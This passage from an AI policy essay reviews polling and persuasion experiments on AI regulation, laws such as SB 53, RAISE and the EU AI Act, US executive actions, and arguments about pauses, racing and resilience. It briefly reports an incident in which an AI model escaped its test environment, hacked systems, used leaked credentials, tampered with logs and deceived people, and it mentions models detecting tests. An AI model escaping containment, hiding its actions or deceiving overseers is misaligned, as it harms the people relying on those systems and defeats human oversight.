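This experiment did not test framing. Everyone read the same balanced introductions to AI's benefits and risks, so the 12 points measure what people wanted, not how far an alarming message would have moved them. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. This would be expected if raising perceived risk raises support for safety rules, but those people may differ in other ways. Respondents with high incomes, more education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Most senior officials belong to that group,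 so they may be less cautious than the public they represent.

How a pollster asks the question can affect support for regulation more than any of the messages above. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters that asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways.

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
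| Mandatory standards or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Support mandatory safety testing before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities? | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch? | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review? | 65% | 22% |
| Support a formal review before release? | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government or by companies? | 62% | 24% |
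| Support federal national-security testing? | 59% | 23% |

The questions describe different policies, so the 19-point range isn't purely an effect of wording. National-security testing may be less popular than mandatory standards however a pollster describes it. But a large majority supports oversight in every version, so the finding that Americans favour it doesn't depend on any single question.

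Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. A ban on AI more powerful than today's won 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% when it was mandatory standards. The poll also asked about banning a local data centre, with the ban worded identically each time. Support was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when it was one with safeguards. Campaigners for and against a ban could each quote an accurate figure from this poll, so readers would need to know which alternative was offered.

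### Arguments in person and events in the news

A full argument might change people's views more than a headline does. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

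The shift in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from broad ranges. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, but the average rose by only 6 points, from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. Experts may have heard the arguments before or been better at spotting weaknesses in them, but ten people are too few to tell. The study also had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. The survey had no question about regulation, but 93% of respondents agreed before the talk that reducing the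 risk of extinction should be a global priority, and 96% agreed after it.

Real events may persuade people who are unmoved by arguments. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups that used dials to record their reactions to a script. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the "Hugging Face" incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

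The incident may not be the only cause of the improvement. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, and focus groups can't reliably measure an effect. More important for policy, the July participants also supported six proposed measures, including government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A rival script that promised huge gains in health, food production and the economy was poorly received because people didn't believe it.

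### How long the effects last, and what could cancel them

Most of these studies measured opinions within minutes of a single message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. A campaign that repeated its message for months might have a more lasting effect, but one exposure is not enough to tell.

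In a real campaign, opponents would also attack the warnings, but none of the randomised experiments described here showed people a warning about AI and then an attack on it. The closest test was the balanced political statement, which raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the pessimistic one. This suggests that mentioning AI's benefits weakens a warning without cancelling it, though an AI company's advertisements would probably be less balanced than that statement.

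Nearly all the large studies recruited people through online panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys. Researchers can match a panel to the population by age, sex and education, but its members may still be unusually comfortable with technology. Participants may also understand "AI" differently. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* describes AI as a "varied and shifting concept", and someone who pictures a chatbot may want different rules from someone who pictures an autonomous weapon.

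Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in the first half of 2024, two years before the incidents that alarmed the focus groups. The same headlines might now be more believable, or so familiar that they wouldn't change anyone's mind.

Finally, people can tell a pollster that AI needs regulation without giving anything up. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A politician could reasonably conclude that most voters want AI regulation but few would change their vote to get it.

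### What persuades and what justifies

How well a message persuades people doesn't show whether it is true. A headline about extinction would presumably raise people's estimate of the danger whether the real probability were one in ten or one in ten million. Likewise, the poor results for extinction in message tests are no evidence that the danger is small. The strength of Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on whether voters find the subject interesting.

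Public opinion does matter to a different part of the case for government action, which is who may impose a risk on everyone else. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Voters have no special knowledge of whether such AI would be dangerous, but Häggström objected to launching a superintelligence because most people had not consented to it, and the poll is relevant evidence about consent. Still, agreeing with a one-sentence statement is much less than casting an informed vote.

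Campaigners who talk about jobs or data centres to reduce the risk of extinction may also find that people want policies that address only those concerns. Someone who fears unemployment may want retraining or a tax on robots, and someone angry about a data centre may be satisfied if the company builds it in another county. None of these measures would make a superintelligence easier to control. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* expresses the hope that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which would also help against catastrophe, but acknowledges that this is the least proven part of its argument.

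A real incident can persuade people and also give them a reason to change their minds, but it may persuade them of more than it supports. An AI's escape from a test is evidence mainly for the early steps towards loss of control. An audience that has just compared the story to *Terminator* may take it as proof of the later steps too.

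## How governments and campaigners have used the stakes to justify action

Officials have to justify their actions publicly, so their laws, orders and speeches show which stakes they expected to persuade people. These documents are weaker evidence of why the officials acted. A famous warning may have influenced a law that followed it, but drafting often takes months or years, and politicians may only have quoted the warning to support a bill they already wanted.

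### From an extinction warning to a testing institute

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no government imposed one. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Hundreds of researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it.

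About a week after the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration opened with AI's opportunities and did not mention extinction.

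The summit led Britain to launch the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which ran the July 2026 hacking tests. It also led governments to commission the scientific assessment that Bengio and colleagues produce. But the extinction statement was not the only cause. The institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced models, for which the British government had announced £100 million in April 2023, a month before the statement. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they put more stress on crime and national security, but it went on testing leading models. A government can evidently justify much the same tests by citing quite different stakes.

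### When losing the race is the danger

Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump cancelled an order by Joe Biden that required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government. According to *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), the objection was that the requirement could slow innovation and cause America to lose its lead over China.

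*Winning the Race*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says the winner will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. Most of its 90 or so proposals would speed up AI, for instance by removing rules and granting permits for data centres faster. However, the plan also calls for testing leading models for national-security risks, so treating defeat as the main danger doesn't rule out safety work.

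In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order on the most advanced AI models, saying, according to PBS, that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a version on 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government up to 30 days to review a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a clause stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

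Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, and the Center for American Progress reports that the public lost access to both models. They returned on 1 July, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, then launched it more widely after the administration approved in July.

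Critics on the left and right have concluded that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. They include the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, which makes the argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) uses the administration's own reasoning against it, warning that the restrictions could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win.

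An administration that had treated losing the AI race as the danger took two of the country's strongest models off the market for almost three weeks. Fear of the models' hacking ability is a plausible reason. But the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court and in public since February, so outsiders can't tell how much the stated danger mattered.

### What the laws count as a catastrophe

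California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a law about "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a leading AI model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
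- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The catastrophe in the LEAP forecasts is the death of a tenth of humanity, 16 million times the 50 deaths in SB 53's definition. Someone who thinks AI could never cause human extinction can therefore still support SB 53, for the same reasons they support safety rules for aircraft. The definition leaves out some of the worst outcomes. It doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, which would involve no single incident, and the law exempts risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which might include some steps towards a seizure of power.

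SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. Supporters of both bills warned of much the same dangers. The main change was that SB 53 demanded less, and a group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency.

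New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the act closer to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Some of these state rules may not last, because members of Congress have discussed overriding them. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily set aside certain state laws.

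The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that did not originate in extinction warnings. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to help trade in AI within Europe. During later negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models to address "systemic risk", which means serious harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole that can spread widely. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce these risks and report serious incidents. The Act's introductory text lists loss of human control as one of several risks, alongside weapons, discrimination and disinformation.

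The European definition has no minimum number of deaths, so officials can act on slower and less visible harms than SB 53 covers. But developers can't easily tell in advance what it covers.

### One resignation and two opposite conclusions

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and care more about beating their competitors than about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, supported him. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company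 had no concrete plan for controlling systems smarter than their makers.

That article also credits Coxon with bringing together Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk, but the only evidence it offers is the timing. Members of both parties had been discussing a federal framework since June, and over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. Coxon may have sped the bill up, but he is unlikely to be the only reason for it.

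His effect on Senator Bernie Sanders is a little easier to see. Sanders had already called for regulation, and he cited the resignation as evidence that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. Two weeks later he presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Bannon, a former Trump adviser, agreed with Sanders that Washington was too slow to restrain AI.

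Hallas (2026) describes in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* how Trump had largely dismissed such worries as fearmongering. The day before Sanders presented his bill, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026) quotes this speech in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* and argues that both the panic about rogue machines and the utopian promises rest on misleading metaphors that distract lawmakers from how the software works.

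Sinha objects to describing the Hugging Face incident with phrases such as "rogue agency", and instead says that AI agents got past barriers, used leaked credentials to enter a company's servers and tampered with logs. Plainer language like this would help, but the danger would remain. What happened is still a good reason to require companies to report incidents. It is a much weaker reason to ban superintelligence, because the case for a ban depends on what far more capable systems would do.

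### Which measures need which premises

Trump and Sanders both assume that superintelligence is possible and would be extremely powerful. They support opposite policies because they disagree about whether anyone could control it and whether other countries would stop developing it. The table shows how much six common proposals depend on such assumptions.

| Measure | How likely must catastrophe be? | Must it be irreversible? | What about forgone benefits? | Must rivals comply? |
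|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Ordinary accidents are reason enough | No | Almost none | No |
| Independent testing | A small chance is enough if the tests find real faults | No, though this strengthens the case | Small if reviews take weeks | No |
| Licensing | Likely enough to justify blocking some safe products | Not strictly, but the case is much stronger if it is | Moderate, since useful models may arrive late or never | Partly, since users may turn to foreign models |
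| A long pause | Likely enough to outweigh years of lost benefits | Nearly always | Must be smaller than the harm avoided | Yes |
| Subsidies for beneficial uses | Any probability | No | Must be large, in areas that markets neglect | No |
| Sharing the gains | Any probability | No, though lasting inequality strengthens the case | Gains must be large enough to share | Partly, since companies and capital can move |

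An optimist might expect AI to cure most diseases and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, while a pessimist might put it at 20%. Both should want companies to report incidents, the pessimist for early warning and the optimist because a concealed accident could later turn the public against a useful technology. Independent testing also suits both, provided that reviews are short and somebody acts on the results. A bad test could still mislead them, especially if the model detects that it is being tested.

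Optimists and pessimists can also agree on some subsidies. A pessimist would reasonably object to government funding for more powerful general models, but funding faster clinical trials or the delivery of existing drugs to poor countries would not make loss of control or a coup more likely. It would also do more to provide the cures optimists hope for than adding another molecule to those waiting to be tested.

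A government can pass a law now that raises taxes and payments only if AI profits become enormous. Sharing the gains may seem pointless to someone who expects extinction and premature to someone who expects modest growth, but such a law costs little if profits never grow that large. People also have more power to demand it while employers still need their work.

The two views differ more sharply on licensing. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a regulator's test catches 80% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator blocks 8 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, or about 12 safe models for every dangerous one. That may be too many if a dangerous model could cause a damaging but recoverable cyberattack, but it is a small loss if the model could permanently disempower humanity. The regulator could reduce the loss by letting developers fix a failed model and try again,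 which they can do only if they know the standard. A published standard is therefore better than a secret one on either view.

The case for a long pause depends on more of these premises than the case for any other measure in the table. Catastrophe must be likely, the pause must make it less likely, and other countries must either stop too or be so far behind that their progress hardly matters. Polls that find majority support for a pause don't show that any of these premises are true.

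### Precaution and the cost of waiting

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it needs to be before people may ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the danger from AI carry the heavier burden.

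Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is 500,000 times that limit. Even the 0.12% that the sceptics gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise is 12,000 times the limit.

One objection to Price's rule is that people could block any technology by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. This is fair, but his rule covers when to take a danger seriously, not what to do about it. An emergency room will keep patients with chest pain for tests, which are cheap and safe, but surgeons don't operate on all of them.

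Accelerationists such as Andreessen raise the harder objection that people will die if AI is delayed. A pause could also leave the world without a tool it needs against another catastrophe, such as a pandemic, so precaution can be a reason against waiting as well as for it.

This objection gets stronger as the delay gets longer. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 5 million people die during a 30-day review. No model could prevent all of those deaths from the day of its release. Even if one could, the review would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 1,600. During a ten-year pause, about 620 million people would die at the present rate. If advanced AI could have saved many of them, supporters of the pause have to go beyond a general appeal to caution and show what people would learn or build in that time.

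Their best reply is that a government can end a pause when new evidence arrives, while nobody can reverse extinction. This is a good reason to give every pause an end date that legislators must vote to extend. A permanent ban like the one Sanders proposes gives up part of this advantage, although a later Congress could repeal it.

### Must one country win first?

The race argument is that a country that slows down will still face the danger from superintelligence, but a rival will control the technology. Critics answer that haste on either side raises the chance of a disaster that would harm both, which can be true even if the race argument is right.

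Two countries, A and B, each choose to be careful or to rush. A safe victory is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth zero to everyone. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time. The table shows A's expected value under two views of how bad it is to lose when there is no catastrophe.

| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | Value to A if losing is worth 20 | Value to A if losing is worth 80 |
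|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5% | 57 | 86 |
| Only A rushes | 15% | 78 | 83 |
| Only B rushes | 15% | 24 | 70 |
| Both rush | 25% | 45 | 68 |

If losing is worth 20, A and B each do better by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush and get 45, when both could have had 57 by being careful. An agreement to be careful would help them, but only if each could check that the other was keeping it, which is the purpose of the inspections in Plan A. If losing is worth 80, each does better by being careful, whatever the other does, so neither needs an agreement.

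The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how bad coming second would be, and governments can influence that. They could promise to share medical advances, or accept limits on military uses of AI that the other side can verify. When a president announces that the winner takes everything, defeat looks worse to officials in China as well as to people at home. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a more formal model and found that greater hostility between competing teams increases the danger. More surprisingly, they found that the danger can also grow when the teams know more about each other's progress.

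Amodei makes a more careful version of the argument for racing, which is that a lead gives democracies time to work on safety. This makes them safer only if they use the time that way. Coxon complained partly that two American companies were racing each other, and a national lead over China does little for safety if neither company will slow down unless the other does. A rule binding both companies would remove that pressure, though it might also use up some of the lead.

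### Emergency powers and company interests

Governments can also use extreme stakes to justify extreme powers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August 2026 but did not publish it, and that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government that secretly lets its own party use the newest models before an election and refuses the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under secret rules voters might never find out. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as continuing Trump's preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rule-making.

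This is a stronger argument against unchecked power to stop a release than against having any such power. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Center would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic has also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The article calls the June action "arbitrary" and says it came only after the release. Anyone who fears an AI-enabled coup has a further reason to insist on limits to the government's power over releases.

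Some also suspect that frightening claims serve the companies that make them. Price quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial claiming that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and he felt the need to deny that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

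The part about investment is plausible, since a product that could transform the world sounds valuable. The part about regulation has held up poorly, because legislators in California, New York and Congress have cited catastrophic risks as a reason to regulate. Large companies could still benefit from rules that only they can afford to follow. SB 53 and RAISE mostly avoid this by placing their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but requiring every developer to have a licence could protect the leading companies from new competitors.

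People who dismiss warnings about AI can also have a financial interest in doing so. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, calls the extinction warnings nonsense. We can't judge how dangerous AI is from his interest or Anthropic's. It is more useful to ask whether a company supports rules that would cost it money, and whether people with nothing to sell agree with its claims.

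### Putting resilience first

Accelerationists and people who fear extinction often both expect superintelligence to sweep aside the organisations, laws and habits that normally slow change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject this assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. They also criticise those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

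Many sceptics only point out that clinical trials will delay AI's cures, but Kapoor and colleagues would also ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

On risk, they want many kinds of defence, of which making AI pursue the right goals is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected and write that it "must become central". It could include screening orders for dangerous DNA, fixing weaknesses in hospital software and keeping spare equipment for the electricity grid. These measures don't depend on China's cooperation or a particular probability of catastrophe, and most are worth having even if AI never causes a disaster. They also help after a dangerous model has spread. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, loses control of them, and export controls can then help only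 at certain points, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

Resilience is a much weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, since a system that could defeat all of humanity could presumably get past spare transformers and repaired software. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to such abilities. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, and their confidence depends partly on results that could change.

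Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to change slowly, which creates a problem for their own proposal. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI system may take just as long to repair its software, while an attacker can use a new model without a committee's approval. If institutions are that slow, governments need to begin the work they propose well before knowing which attacks to prepare for.
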